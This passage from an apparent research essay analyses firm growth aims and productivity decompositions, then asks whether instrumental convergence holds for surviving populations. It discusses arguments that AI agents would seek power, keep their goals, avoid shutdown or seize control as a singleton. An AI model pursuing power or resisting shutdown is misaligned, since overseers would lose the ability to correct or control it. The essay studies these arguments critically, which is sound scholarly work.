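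All these survival studies group firms by how much they grew, not by how much their owners wanted them to grow. If many ambitious owners end up in the group with the worst sales growth, owners who seek growth could fail more often than those who don't, even though firms that grow fail less often.

### Old firms are mostly small, but most jobs are in large ones

Firms can also survive for a long time without growing. In the Dutch records, 64% of observations showed no change in staff over three years. A 2003 American survey, which Hurst and Pugsley also report, gave a similar figure of 66% for firms with fewer than 20 employees, and 73% for those more than 20 years old. Such surveys include only firms that have survived, so they show that a small firm can last for decades but not how likely it is to do so. They also don't separate out family firms, which Gomez-Mejia and colleagues' study of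 Spanish olive mills examines more closely.

Hurst and Pugsley's figures for American employers in 2005 show how different the population looks when we count firms and when we count their workers:

| | Firms up to 10 years old | Firms 10 to 25 years old | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms with fewer than 20 employees | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Share of employment in those firms | 45% | 25% | 19% |

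Small firms make up almost as large a share of the older group as of the younger one, but they employ a much smaller share of its workers. We would expect this if a few firms in each generation grow a lot while most stay small. However, the columns describe different firms in the same year, so some of the contrast may come from differences between generations.

Among firms of all ages in 2007, those with fewer than 20 employees made up 90% of employers and had about 20% of the workers, while those with 100 or more made up only about 2% but had about 65% of the workers. Another 21.7 million businesses had no employees and accounted for less than 4% of sales. More recent totals are similar, though they define "small" more broadly. The Olin Brookings Commission counts 99% of America's 33 million firms as small businesses and puts employment in small and medium-sized firms at just over 61 million.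 American private employers have more than 130 million workers, so over half work for the few firms that are larger.

An economy can therefore consist mostly of small firms while large firms employ most of its workers. But unequal luck could produce the same pattern even if nobody were ambitious.

### Aims, growth and survival in the same firms

The American panel of founders comes closest to a direct test, because it recorded founders' aims at the start and then followed their ventures. In 2010, 162 of the original founders were earning revenue from the business they had been setting up in 2006. Of these, 28.3% had said in 2006 that they wanted it to be as large as possible, compared with 24.3% of all the founders. Both figures use the 2006 answers, so the four-point difference is a selection term, with every firm counted equally, and cannot reflect founders changing their minds. It implies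 that founders who wanted a large firm were about 23% more likely than the others to have a working business four years later.

With only 162 survivors, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five. The panel also provides little evidence about growth. Hurst and Pugsley report that nearly all the surviving firms had at most one employee in 2010, so the ambitious founders' firms had had almost no chance to outgrow the others. A term weighted by capital or staff might be very different after twenty years, when a handful of firms could employ most of the workers.

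Of the three conditions, variation in aims is the best supported. There is good evidence that firm size persists, less direct evidence that individual managers' motivation does, and hardly any evidence of persistence after a change of owner. Some longitudinal evidence, mainly from Sweden, suggests that owners who want growth tend to get more of it, but it is unclear whether they also fail more often. The American panel measured aims, growth and exit together, but it followed too few firms for too short a time to show whether competition raises or lowers the share of firms that seek growth.

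## How much measured change in industries comes from a changing mix of firms?

Economists have tracked firms' productivity and wage bills far more closely than their owners' aims. Statistical offices collect these figures every year for most sizeable firms, so researchers can check whether an industry's average productivity rose because individual firms improved or because more productive firms took over more of the work. Their results show how much a changing mix of firms can matter for traits easier to measure than ambition.

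### Five parts of an industry average

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, set out the most common method. They sort factories into those that operate at both dates, those that open in between and those that close. Let q be a factory's share of the industry, z its productivity and z̄ the industry's average at the first date. The change in the average is then

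Δz̄ = Σ qΔz + Σ ΔqΔz + Σ Δq(z − z̄) − Σ q(z − z̄) + Σ q′(z′ − z̄)

The first three sums cover continuing factories, the fourth covers those that closed, and the last covers new ones. The same arithmetic works for any trait. The table applies it to the 100 firms, weighted by capital. It uses the version in which a tenth of the surviving steady firms' capital switched to growth-seeking and the growth-seekers' share rose by 19.4 points.

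| Part | What it measures | Term of the Price equation | The 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within | Continuing firms change, at their starting shares | Within-member | +7.2 points |
| Cross | Firms that change also gain or lose share | Within-member | −0.5 points |
| Between | Continuing firms gain or lose share | Selection | +15.9 points |
| Exit | Firms above or below the average close | Selection | −3.2 points |
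| Entry | New firms differ from the old average | Newcomers | 0 |

Exit counts as selection because a firm that closes has a fitness of zero. The between and exit parts add up to the selection term of 12.7 points, and listing them separately shows that closures reduced the growth-seekers' share by 3.2 points. The cross part is slightly negative because the steady firms that changed their aims held a smaller share of the capital at the end than at the start.

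Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, shows that this method is the Price equation with terms added for entry and exit and the within-member term split in two. He prefers the Price form because one can apply it first to industries and then to the firms inside each industry, and the parts still add up exactly. Researchers using the older method usually break down each industry's change separately and then average the results, with weights that differ between studies.

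Leaving out the industry level can be misleading. Suppose a new estate agency produces more per worker than other estate agencies, but less than the average firm in the country. A one-level split compares it with all firms, so its arrival counts as a loss of productivity. A two-level split counts it as a gain among estate agencies and measures the growth of a low-productivity industry separately. Changes in firms' growth aims would also need to be split at both levels, since ambitious founders may cluster in fast-growing industries.

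### How large is the selection part?

Holm applied the two-level split to Danish firms with at least eight full-time workers, measuring value added per worker and weighting firms by employment. His records cover two periods:

| | 1992–1999 | 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Total growth in productivity | 3.4% | 22.6% |
| Selection between firms in an industry | 2.2 points (64%) | 4.9 points (22%) |
| Exit | 1.0 points (30%) | 1.2 points (5%) |
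| Entry | 1.2 points (34%) | 6.3 points (28%) |
| Selection between industries | −0.8 points (−22%) | 3.3 points (15%) |
| Change within firms | −0.2 points (−6%) | 6.9 points (30%) |

Selection between firms added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in the first period and 0.5 in the second. Its share of growth fell from 64% to 22% because the other sources of growth increased more.

The size of the selection part also depends on how often productivity is measured. Between 2000 and 2008, Danish productivity grew by 16.8%. When Holm compared only the first and last years, selection between firms accounted for 4.8 points. When he split each year's change and added up the results, selection accounted for 17.2 points, more than the total growth, and the contribution from change within firms became negative. Selection in these splits depends on a firm's productivity at the start of the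 interval, and productivity in 2000 is a poor predictor of which firms will be hiring in 2007. Holm concludes that results for intervals of different lengths are arguably not comparable. For growth aims, the choice of interval would matter less if owners kept the same aims for decades than if their ambition fluctuated.

Most of the productivity growth in American factories came from change within factories. Foster and colleagues found that multifactor productivity, which is output relative to labour, capital and materials combined, rose by about 10% between 1977 and 1987. The within part accounted for 48% of the rise, the cross part for 34% and the between part for −8%. The replacement of closing factories by new ones accounted for the other 26%. In the Price equation's terms, continuing factories' own changes made up 82% of the total. If the trait is output per hour and factories are weighted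 by hours worked, that share falls to 63% and the between part rises to 8%.

*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) applied the same method to manufacturing in four countries, using data on about 36,000 firms from 2000 to 2007. Shifts of employment between continuing firms accounted for 10% of productivity growth in the median French industry, 9% in the American, 6% in the British and −1% in the German. The study could not measure entry and exit, because a firm missing from its records might still have been in business.

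These figures are much lower than the Danish ones, although Dosi and colleagues also added up yearly changes. The Danish figures include services, but part of the gap probably comes from the formulas. Holm multiplies a firm's gain in share by its productivity at the start of the year, whereas Dosi and colleagues use the average of its productivity at the start and end. If firms' productivity falls as they take on staff, Holm's formula gives a larger gain from selection and a larger loss within firms than the formula Dosi and colleagues use.

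Dosi and colleagues also tested directly whether more productive firms grow faster. Productivity explained between 14% and 19% of the variation in sales growth in the median industry of each country. Nearly all of this came from changes in productivity rather than its level, so firms that had long been productive did not grow much faster than others. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, found the same for new American firms. More productive newcomers were also more likely to survive, though productivity explained only a modest part of the variation in exit.

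A trait that is only weakly correlated with growth can still change a lot on average through selection. Holm reports a correlation of only 0.03 between Danish firms' productivity in 2007 and their growth over the next three years. Yet in a one-level split, selection accounted for 83% of the change in average productivity. This is possible because the selection term also depends on how much firms differ, and their productivity differs greatly.

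Growth-seeking, scored as 0 or 1, has no such extremes. Suppose that growth-seekers hold a fifth of the capital, that firms' three-year growth factors average about 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the correlation between growth-seeking and growth is 0.03. The growth-seekers' share then rises by 0.6 percentage points in three years. Their capital grows about 1.25 percentage points a year faster than other firms', and at that rate they would hold half of all capital in about 110 years.

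### When the average falls and the typical factory's figure rises

The labour share is the fraction of value added that goes to workers as pay. In American manufacturing it fell from 61% in 1967 to 41% in 2012, according to *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline* (Kehrig and Vincent, 2020). Yet the typical factory's labour share rose by more than three percentage points over the same period. The overall share fell because a growing part of value added came from factories with low labour shares.

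In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues attribute the fall in the labour share to a changing mix of firms. In their account, the most efficient firms in each industry need less labour for each dollar of sales, and these "superstar" firms have gained market share. They find that the fall came largely from reallocation between firms rather than from a fall in the unweighted mean labour share, which counts every firm equally.

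In the published version, Autor and colleagues (2020) also compared 388 manufacturing industries and found that the labour share fell most where sales became most concentrated. This relationship disappeared when they measured concentration by employment instead of sales, probably because some firms with huge sales employ relatively few people. In all six sectors of the American economy they examined, firms with a larger share of their industry's sales had lower labour shares.

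The comparison between industries is better evidence for the direction of the effect they propose than for its size. When an industry's four largest firms gained one percentage point of its sales over five years, its labour share tended to fall by about 0.15 points. One point was also their average gain every five years, but the labour share fell by 2.2 points. Most of any reallocation between firms must therefore have happened without a rise in the top four's share of sales.

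Kehrig and Vincent attribute the fall in industries' labour share to factories whose own labour share fell as they grew. They dispute that superstars took over by growing faster, and they rule out entry, exit and falling labour shares at factories that were already large. Suppose, for example, that three factories each produce one unit of value added and pay 60% of it to workers. One triples its value added while its labour share drops to 30%. The other two stay the same size, and their labour shares rise to 62%. The industry's labour share falls from 60% to 42.8%, even though the typical factory's has risen.

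The selection term is zero, even though the change looks like selection, because all three factories started with the same labour share. The industry therefore could not have shifted toward factories where the share was already low, and the within-member term accounts for the whole fall of 17.2 points. The five-part split divides that fall into a within part of −8.7 points and a cross part of −8.5. The unweighted mean also falls by 8.7 points, so someone who counts everything beyond that as reallocation would attribute about half of the fall to a changing mix. The two research teams may therefore disagree more about which changes should count as reallocation than about what happened.

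Kehrig and Vincent also found that the low labour shares rebounded after five to eight years. Selection depends on persistent differences, so it could hardly have built up a 20-point fall over 45 years from differences that fade within a decade.

Markups, the ratio of a firm's price to the cost of making one more unit, show a similar gap. Autor and colleagues report that the aggregate markup rose more than the typical firm's. This could be because sales shifted toward firms that already charged high markups, or because a few firms raised their markups as they grew.

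### Car dealers who chose better

Competition can also improve an average without removing anyone. *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (Huffman, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,170 American dealerships that sold one manufacturer's cars between 2017 and 2019. Each year, a dealer could join a bonus scheme under one of two contracts. One cost $40,000 to join, and the other cost $20,000 but paid smaller bonuses per car. In 20% of cases, a participating dealer's choice turned out less profitable than an alternative, at an average cost of $18,453 a year.

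Dealers with more competition made fewer mistakes. The mistake rate was about 12% in the most competitive local markets and 23% in the most concentrated. Huffman and colleagues then compared each dealer with itself across years as its local market changed. They estimated that moving from perfect competition to a market in which one rival makes all the other sales would raise the mistake rate by 17.6 percentage points.

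When Huffman and colleagues left out the 461 dealers (11.1%) that closed during the three years, the estimated effect rose slightly, from 17.6 points to 18.4. It should have shrunk if competition worked by driving careless dealers out of business. They conclude that competition made surviving dealers choose better.

That comparison is a weak test because an estimate based on changes within each dealer leaves little room for exit to matter. The comparison between markets is more informative, and it also stayed nearly the same. Exit rates did not clearly differ between more and less competitive markets. The possible effect of exit was also limited. If the dealers that closed had made mistakes 33% of the time, removing them would have lowered the overall rate only from 20% to about 18.4%.

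Huffman and colleagues acknowledge that three years is a short time for selection to work. They also point out that the dealers that closed may have been the least able to improve, so a sample of survivors may exaggerate how much competition improves the average dealer. The study counts dealers equally, so it doesn't show whether better decision-makers gained sales. Still, it is a clear case of an industry moving closer to profit maximisation mainly through the within-member term, whereas Friedman's argument would suggest selection.

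### Sorting that looks like learning

Huffman and colleagues also found that dealers founded during the study made mistakes 33% of the time, compared with 20% for established dealers. Dealers may learn from experience, but the same gap could appear without any learning if careless dealers closed more often. For example, if 33 of 100 new dealers chose badly every year and 67 chose well, and 16 of the careless dealers then closed, 17 of the remaining 84 would be careless, or about 20%. The newer dealers may also have been less careful from the start than the established dealers were when they opened. Huffman and colleagues leave open whether selection or learning explains the gap.

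Sorting can mislead researchers even when they can't see the trait that drives it. Suppose that half of all new firms have a 20% chance of failing each year and the other half have a 5% chance, and that these risks never change. In the first year, 12.5% of firms fail. After ten years, most of the riskier firms have failed, and the yearly failure rate among the survivors is only 7.3%. An observer might wrongly conclude that firms become safer with experience.

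The remedy is to follow the same firms from the start, including those that later close. Foster and colleagues followed factories that opened between 1972 and 1977. In 1977, the newcomers that would close within the next ten years produced about 17% less per hour than established factories that stayed open. The newcomers that would survive produced only about 6% less, so closures removed the weaker ones. By 1987, the survivors had narrowed their gap to about 2%, which suggests they had also learned. A survey of only the survivors in 1987 could not have separated the two effects.

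A survey of owners' aims has the same weakness. If owners of twenty-year-old firms were more ambitious than owners of new ones, owners might have come to want growth over time, less ambitious owners might have given up sooner, or founders might have been more ambitious twenty years ago.

### Traits that travel with growth-seeking

Even researchers who follow every firm can credit selection to the wrong trait. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016), in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*, adapt a method from biology that separates direct selection on a trait from the indirect effect of selection on others. With two traits and no changes within firms, the change in the average of the first is

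Δz̄₁ = β₁Var(z₁) + β₂Cov(z₁,z₂)

Here β₁ is the slope of fitness, relative to the average, on the first trait among firms with the same value of the second trait, and β₂ is the slope on the second trait among firms with the same value of the first.

Young firms are probably more likely than old ones to seek growth. Suppose 50 of our 100 firms are young and 50 are old, and 15 of the young firms and five of the old ones seek growth. Each firm starts with one unit of capital. Over a decade, young steady firms double their capital, while old steady firms stay the same size. Growth-seeking does slight harm, so growth-seekers end with 0.1 units less than steady firms of the same age.

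At the end, growth-seekers hold 33 of 148 units. Their share has risen from 20% to 22.3%, although they did worse than steady firms in both age groups. Direct selection against growth-seeking lowered their share by 1.1 percentage points, and selection for youth raised it by 3.4. This is not drift toward growth-seeking, because wanting growth did not help any firm grow. The gain is unlikely to continue, since the young firms will be old in the next decade.

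Holm and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 100 firms and three traits. The first trait lowered a firm's growth, the other two raised it, and the first two were almost perfectly correlated. In one typical run, the average of the first trait rose slightly, by 0.08. Direct selection lowered the average by 0.53, but the trait's correlation with the second trait raised it by 0.50. The third trait happened to be weakly correlated with the first in that run, which added 0.11 and turned a small fall into a rise.

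Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing firms of the same age and trade. Productivity is harder to adjust for, because ambition may lead founders to develop better products. Comparing equally productive firms would then hide part of the benefit of ambition. It would be better to adjust only for productivity at the time owners state their aims.

### What would it take to split growth aims?

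None of these studies measured what owners wanted, so their percentages can't be applied to growth-seeking. If selection accounts for only a small part of the change in productivity, there might be more room for aims to matter. Holm cites economists who argue that a productive firm's managers may pursue something other than growth, so that the effect of productivity depends on how much firms reinvest.

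Dosi and colleagues found that lasting differences between firms, other than productivity, explained more of the variation in sales growth than productivity did. Owners' aims could be among those differences, but so could location, products or access to credit. The data also cover at most seven or eight years for each firm, so a run of luck can look like a lasting difference.

To break down changes in growth aims in the same way, researchers would need to ask owners the same questions at two or more dates, starting early in each firm's life, and link the answers to the firm's capital and staff. They would also need to record closures and the reasons for them, ask new founders about their aims when they enter the industry, and track changes of owner, since a firm's records may continue unbroken after an owner with different aims takes over.

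Holm and colleagues note that a full split requires at least two complete censuses of the population. A census of aims would be expensive, but a large random sample of small firms might be enough if it included nearly all of the largest ones, because a few of them can hold much of the capital. Countries such as Denmark already keep the necessary financial records. They would need to add a regular question, with more than two possible answers, about how large each owner wants the firm to become. For large companies, researchers would first have to decide whether to ask the chief executive, the board or the main shareholders.

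## Is instrumental convergence better stated about surviving populations than about every agent?

Nobody has taken such a census yet, but its results could support one reading of instrumental convergence and count against the other. Owners' answers would directly test the individual reading, which is about what agents will pursue. Testing the population reading, which is about who will come to hold most of the resources, requires tracking where the capital goes.

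### Useful things that people don't pursue

Bostrom's 2012 wording combines two claims that Thorstad separates. The first, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. The second, which he calls Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad grants that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

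Gallow gives a milder example in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he won't try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take and he might well fail. The owner who keeps her firm small makes the same kind of judgement about outside capital.

Gallow argues that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that a much cleverer agent would find the drawbacks of acquiring resources negligible is already assuming something about its desires. For example, a brilliant owner might raise the capital in a week and still hate having investors.

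Goal Pursuit also doesn't specify how much of something agents will pursue. Thorstad observes that most people want some money, few will do serious harm to get it, and hardly anyone wants permanent control over humanity. The argument that AI systems would seize such control depends on an extreme version of the claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and he finds the leading arguments for that version inadequate. Similarly, a firm that wants a second bakery may not want every bakery in the country.

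In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Goal Realization depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and argues that neither of two established accounts of promotion supports Bostrom's alarming conclusions. He also describes older, more hopeful versions of instrumental convergence. John Rawls thought that people want certain "primary goods" whatever their conception of a good life. Kant, on a common interpretation, argued that everyone will sometimes need help and so has reason to want a world in which people help one another. Cooperation may therefore be as good a candidate for a convergent means as accumulation.

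### What would an agent with random goals do?

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose final goals are completely unknown, and represents this ignorance by drawing her desires at random. Each possible course of history gets a number for how well it would satisfy her. The numbers are drawn independently from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. Sia then chooses whatever gives her the highest expected satisfaction.

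In any one-off choice between two options, Gallow proves, she is equally likely to prefer either. He does find three biases in more complicated choices. The illustrations below assume that the numbers all come from the same bell curve:

- Sia leans toward options that leave less to chance. Suppose two options each lead to a certain outcome and a third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. An average of two random numbers varies less than a single one, so the coin toss is less often the best of the three. She picks it about 30% of the time instead of 33%.
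- She leans toward keeping her desires. Suppose she can keep them and choose freely between A and B, or change them and then be sure to choose A. The better of two random numbers beats a third number two times out of three, so she keeps her desires about 67% of the time.
- She leans toward options that allow more choices later. If someone offers her five prizes one at a time, and she can take only one, she passes up the first with a probability of 80%.

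Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources, technology or better thinking. The option that allows more choices can be the more dangerous one, as in his example of Russian roulette. An agent called Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round and, if she survives, face the same decision again. Other things being equal, random desires favour playing the first round, because it leads to more possible decisions.

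Resources often widen later choices. Suppose an owner who saves first can reach any of ten outcomes, while one who doesn't save can reach only two others. If each of the twelve is equally likely to be her favourite, her favourite is among the ten 83% of the time, so an owner with random goals would usually save. Gallow's third bias allows for this. But whether resources widen her choices depends on how she gets them. A gift of money usually does, but an investor's money may pay for a factory while ending her freedom to run the bakery as she likes.

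*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes the idea of a wider choice precise. It describes each option as a lottery, a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. The paper then considers a "random agent", which maximises expected utility and whose utilities are drawn at random. The draw favours no outcome, rules out no pattern of preferences, and has zero probability of making all outcomes equally good. When a random agent chooses between more power and less, convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to take more as less, strict if it is more likely to take more, and absolute if it takes more with probability 1.

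The strength depends on what "wider" means:

| What the more powerful position offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and some others | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift its probabilities slightly in any direction | Absolute |
| A copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and some others | Weak |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | Strict |

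Relabelling makes it possible to compare sets of options that have nothing in common. If we ignore which city is which, a choice among three French cities is wider than a choice between two Italian ones, even though it includes neither Italian city.

Tarsney acknowledges that real options are rarely this neat, because most choices close off something. He also proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the others equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally is sure of a good result in the first position, but has only an 83% chance of one in the second. An agent that wants just one outcome has a 33% chance of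 getting it in the first position and a 50% chance in the second. The position most agents would prefer therefore depends on how many have each kind of goal, and someone who knows nothing about their goals can't tell.

Tarsney's results give some support to survival as a convergent goal and Gallow's do not, mainly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney supposes, with some idealisation, that a living agent could bring about whatever would have followed its death by doing nothing, so survival never narrows its options. In Gallow's main results, being alive and idle is a different history from being dead, and Gallow's agent, Sia, may care about the difference. Real owners can also care about how a result comes about, as when someone who wants to decide the recipes prefers one bakery to another with the same profits.

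### Can we count possible goals?

Thorstad's main target is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, based on counting the ways to shuffle an agent's rewards among the states it could reach. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it likes best. If we shuffle four different rewards among these four states, the highest lands in the room in three quarters of the shufflings, so most shufflings favour avoiding shutdown.

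Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of linked states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states, the highest reward falls there ten times out of thirteen. By the same reasoning, most agents would now enter Dreamland, so the danger would be easy to avoid. If a sensible agent would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do.

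He also doubts that shuffling someone's values reveals much about how that person will behave. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, far more shufflings of his values favour a crime, but he is hardly more likely to commit one. Similarly, we can't work out how many owners have goals that favour expansion by counting the imaginable goals that do.

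Turner himself argues in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* that claims of convergence need assumptions about how agents choose their plans. He imagines standing in a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to bananas and the other to apples. The building prevents him from having both, but it doesn't determine which door he takes. Similarly, the world determines what an agent must give up to follow each plan, but what the agent is willing to give up depends on its goals and ways of thinking.

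One reader objected that counting possibilities can give a good first explanation. If gas fills two connected containers, hardly any arrangements of its particles put more than 55% of them on one side. That explains why someone who closes the door between the containers won't trap that many on one side, even though a fast enough machine could. Turner replied that counting possibilities isn't enough on its own. The gas example works because the particles keep moving and mixing, which makes it reasonable to treat the arrangements as equally likely. Nothing mixes owners' goals in this way. Families, schools and past successes shape them, so we need evidence to know what proportion of owners want growth.

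### The population reading

Competition can give some goals more influence than others without any random draw. The population reading can be stated as follows:

**Suppose that members of a population differ in their disposition to enlarge their holdings, that these dispositions last, and that the holdings of growth-seekers grow faster on average, after allowing for failures. Then growth-seekers' share of all holdings will rise, whatever their final goals, unless newcomers or changes of aim push it back.**

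"Whatever their final goals" means that final goals matter only through their effect on growth.

A rising share need not become a majority. In the replicator equation, growth-seekers who start with a share x₀ reach half of all holdings when their yearly growth advantages add up to ln((1 − x₀)/x₀). If they start with 20%, that total is ln 4, or about 139 percentage points, which takes 46 years at a constant 3-point advantage. If they level off at 2.5 times their original size while steady firms stay the same size, their advantages add up to only ln 2.5, or about 92 points. That is why their share stopped at 38% in the earlier example.

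Bostrom made an argument of this kind in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), eight years before he stated the instrumental convergence thesis. He imagines a future in which people can copy their minds into computers. Some copies, the fitness-maximisers, do only what makes them multiply fastest. Others, called eudaemonic agents, also spend time on things like love, humour and art. He argues that if both kinds exist and nobody intervenes, the fitness-maximisers will prevail even if they start as a minority. The argument doesn't require any agent to change. Bostrom does not predict this future, and he sees no strong reason to think either that competition will reward such single-mindedness or that it won't.

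Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. The eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might keep their numbers while their share of the world's wealth keeps falling. The eight small firms are outcompeted only in the second way. Bostrom doubts that the eudaemonic agents could stay in that position, because the fitness-maximisers might eventually take their property.

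The two readings need different evidence:

| | Individual reading | Population reading |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes about agents | They choose means that suit their ends, and their ends follow some known or assumed pattern | They differ in how far they seek growth, and the differences last |
| What it assumes about circumstances | For most of those ends, growth is worth its cost | Growth-seekers' holdings grow faster, after failures |
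| What it predicts | What an agent will probably do, even on first meeting | How shares of holdings will change over time |
| What it leaves out | How much each agent comes to control | Why any particular agent seeks growth |
| What would count against it | Most agents turn down growth | Growth-seekers gain no share through faster growth |

The owner who keeps her firm small is a counterexample to the claim that every agent seeks growth. She doesn't refute a claim about most agents, but many founders are like her. Only 24% of the American founders surveyed in 2006 wanted the largest business possible. The rest presumably still wanted an income, so this counts against a general desire for unlimited growth more than against a general desire for resources.

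An owner who doesn't seek growth is compatible with the population reading of instrumental convergence, because selection needs owners to differ. But her existence isn't evidence for that reading. The reading fails if growth-seekers' capital grows no faster than other owners', and the studies of firms don't settle whether it does.

### Isn't it obvious that growers grow?

For growth achieved it nearly is, as in Fisher's theorem. But growth-seeking is an aim, and ambitious owners can lose ground as a group.

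The objection is still partly right. The population statement is a mathematical result about what happens *if* certain conditions hold, so it can't replace Bostrom's thesis, which is about what agents are actually likely to do. To compete with his thesis, it would need the further claim that those conditions hold in a wide range of populations. That claim could be false, and the evidence for it is incomplete even for firms.

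The individual reading can become trivial too. Gallow notes that if "power" means being able to pursue one's ends without losing anything, power is useful to everyone by definition, but so are birthday candles that one can have without losing anything. Either reading is informative only when it includes the losses. A single owner may lose control and free time. For growth-seekers as a group, the losses include the capital of firms that fail.

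### Does selection favour growth as a means or as an end?

In the ten-firm example, the owner who loves running a big company does as well as the one who wants money for a hospital. Selection would therefore favour seeking growth for its own sake just as much as seeking it for another goal, so the rise in growth-seeking is no evidence that it is *instrumental*.

This objection is correct, and it can be taken further. An owner who wants growth as a means must eventually spend some of her capital on her final goal. Suppose both firms could grow by 4% a year, but the hospital's founder gives the hospital 2% of her capital each year. Her firm then grows by only 2% a year, and after about 36 years the other firm is twice as large. If she gives nothing until she retires, her firm grows as fast as the other until then, but her capital leaves the trade when she spends it. "Whatever their final goals"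 is therefore exactly true only of goals that don't use up capital.

Bostrom describes a similar shift in biology. People's desires for sex and for raising children once led to many descendants, but contraception has weakened the link. He suggests that if technology and society stopped changing, humans would probably evolve preferences that fit the new conditions better. These might include a strong aversion to birth control, or a desire for reproductive success itself, which had previously been only a result of other desires.

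Over a long enough period, selection might make final goals more alike, whereas under the usual thesis final goals stay different and only the means converge. To find out whether firms' owners share a final goal or only a means, a researcher could ask them what they would accept in place of growth. The founder who wants to build a hospital might sell her firm for a finished hospital, but the owner who loves size for its own sake would not.

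### What does selection explain about one firm?

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that natural selection can explain why a population consists of long-necked giraffes, but not why a particular giraffe has a long neck. If that is right, the population reading can't explain why any particular owner wants growth.

Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, states Sober's question more carefully: why does this giraffe have a long neck, rather than *the same giraffe* having a short one? Sober answers that if selection had favoured short necks over many generations, different giraffes would have been born instead of this one. Karen Neander objected that selection is cumulative. By spreading one trait, it can make the next useful trait more likely to arise, and so help to explain what later individuals are like. Birch's *The negative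 view of natural selection* (2012) also defends a role for selection, arguing that Sober's conclusion rests on a flawed test of what is relevant to an explanation.

Helgeson argues that both sides need to say what makes a giraffe in an imagined history the same individual as one in the real history, but he doesn't take sides on the conclusion. Within a single lifetime this is easy. A runner who thinks she might have finished a race if she had trained harder is clearly thinking about herself, because the imagined runner and the real one share a past. If the two histories separate before an individual is born, there is no shared past to show that the imagined individual and the real one are the same.

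If a firm sought growth in 2000 and still seeks it in 2020, competition between those years can't explain why it seeks growth, because it already did in 2000. Sober's conclusion therefore holds for firms that persist, without any special theory of identity.

There may be exceptions when aims spread from one person to another. Suppose a growing company hires a young baker with no great ambitions, and after five years she leaves to found her own chain. If the company had lost out to its rivals, it might never have hired her, and she might have opened a single shop. She is the same person in both histories because the histories diverge long after her birth. Selection among the older firms therefore helps explain why she wants growth, although her change of mind is not itself selection.

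The population reading can help with prediction even where it explains nothing about an individual. A bank that wants to know who will control the money in an industry can use a forecast of growth-seekers' share of the capital, even though the forecast doesn't explain how those owners came to want growth.

### An agent without rivals

If a single agent holds everything, there is no mix of agents to change. Bostrom calls a world with only one independent decision-maker at the highest level a "singleton". That decision-maker could be a world government, a dictatorship or a very powerful machine. Since no outsider can outgrow it, it can adopt policies that slow its growth, such as taxing fitness-maximisers to support eudaemonic agents. A smaller power that tried the same would lose ground to rivals that didn't. So if instrumental convergence is a claim about surviving populations, it gives no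 reason to expect a singleton to go on seeking growth.

The claim about every agent is most informative when absolute or near-absolute power is within reach. Tarsney points out that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximises expected utility, and that near-absolute power is almost as good. Most such agents would find a real chance of it tempting, unless they already had good prospects without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. Tarsney thinks convergence may reveal relatively little about what agents will do in a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking more may mean giving up a quiet private life. However, selection requires a world of many rivals.

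Stating the thesis about surviving populations may still help explain how an agent became dominant. An agent that outgrew its rivals over a long period was probably a growth-seeker when it won, but selection may have played no part if the agent gained control through a single invention.

### Lasting without growing

Agents can also survive without seeking growth. In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm that keeps a large enough reserve can last for a very long time without any wish to expand. A claim that survivors tend to be growth-seekers would therefore be wrong in many cases. The population reading is about who holds the resources, so "surviving populations" is a slightly misleading name for its subject.

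In the 100-firm example, growth-seekers gained share of the capital even though they failed more often than steady firms. Staying small was still the safer choice for an individual owner.

### Owners who see it coming

Some owners may notice what is happening and change their plans. Bostrom argues that whole societies expecting to be outcompeted may likewise give up their eudaemonic activities before any rival overtakes them. A change that selection would have produced slowly can then happen almost at once.

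Suppose two of the eight steady owners in the ten-firm example fear that larger rivals will take their customers. They accept investors' money at the start and double their capital, as the two original growth-seekers do. Growth-seekers then hold eight of the 14 units of capital, or 57%, up from 20%. In the Price equation, the selection term is +8.6 percentage points and the within-member term is +28.6. The selection term would have been +13.3 if the two owners had not reacted, and it is smaller because two firms that began as steady also grew.

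The threat of selection has therefore caused most of the change while reducing the part that counts as selection. If all eight steady owners had reacted this way, every firm would have doubled, the selection term would have been zero, and every owner would now seek growth. A small selection term is therefore poor evidence that competition didn't matter.

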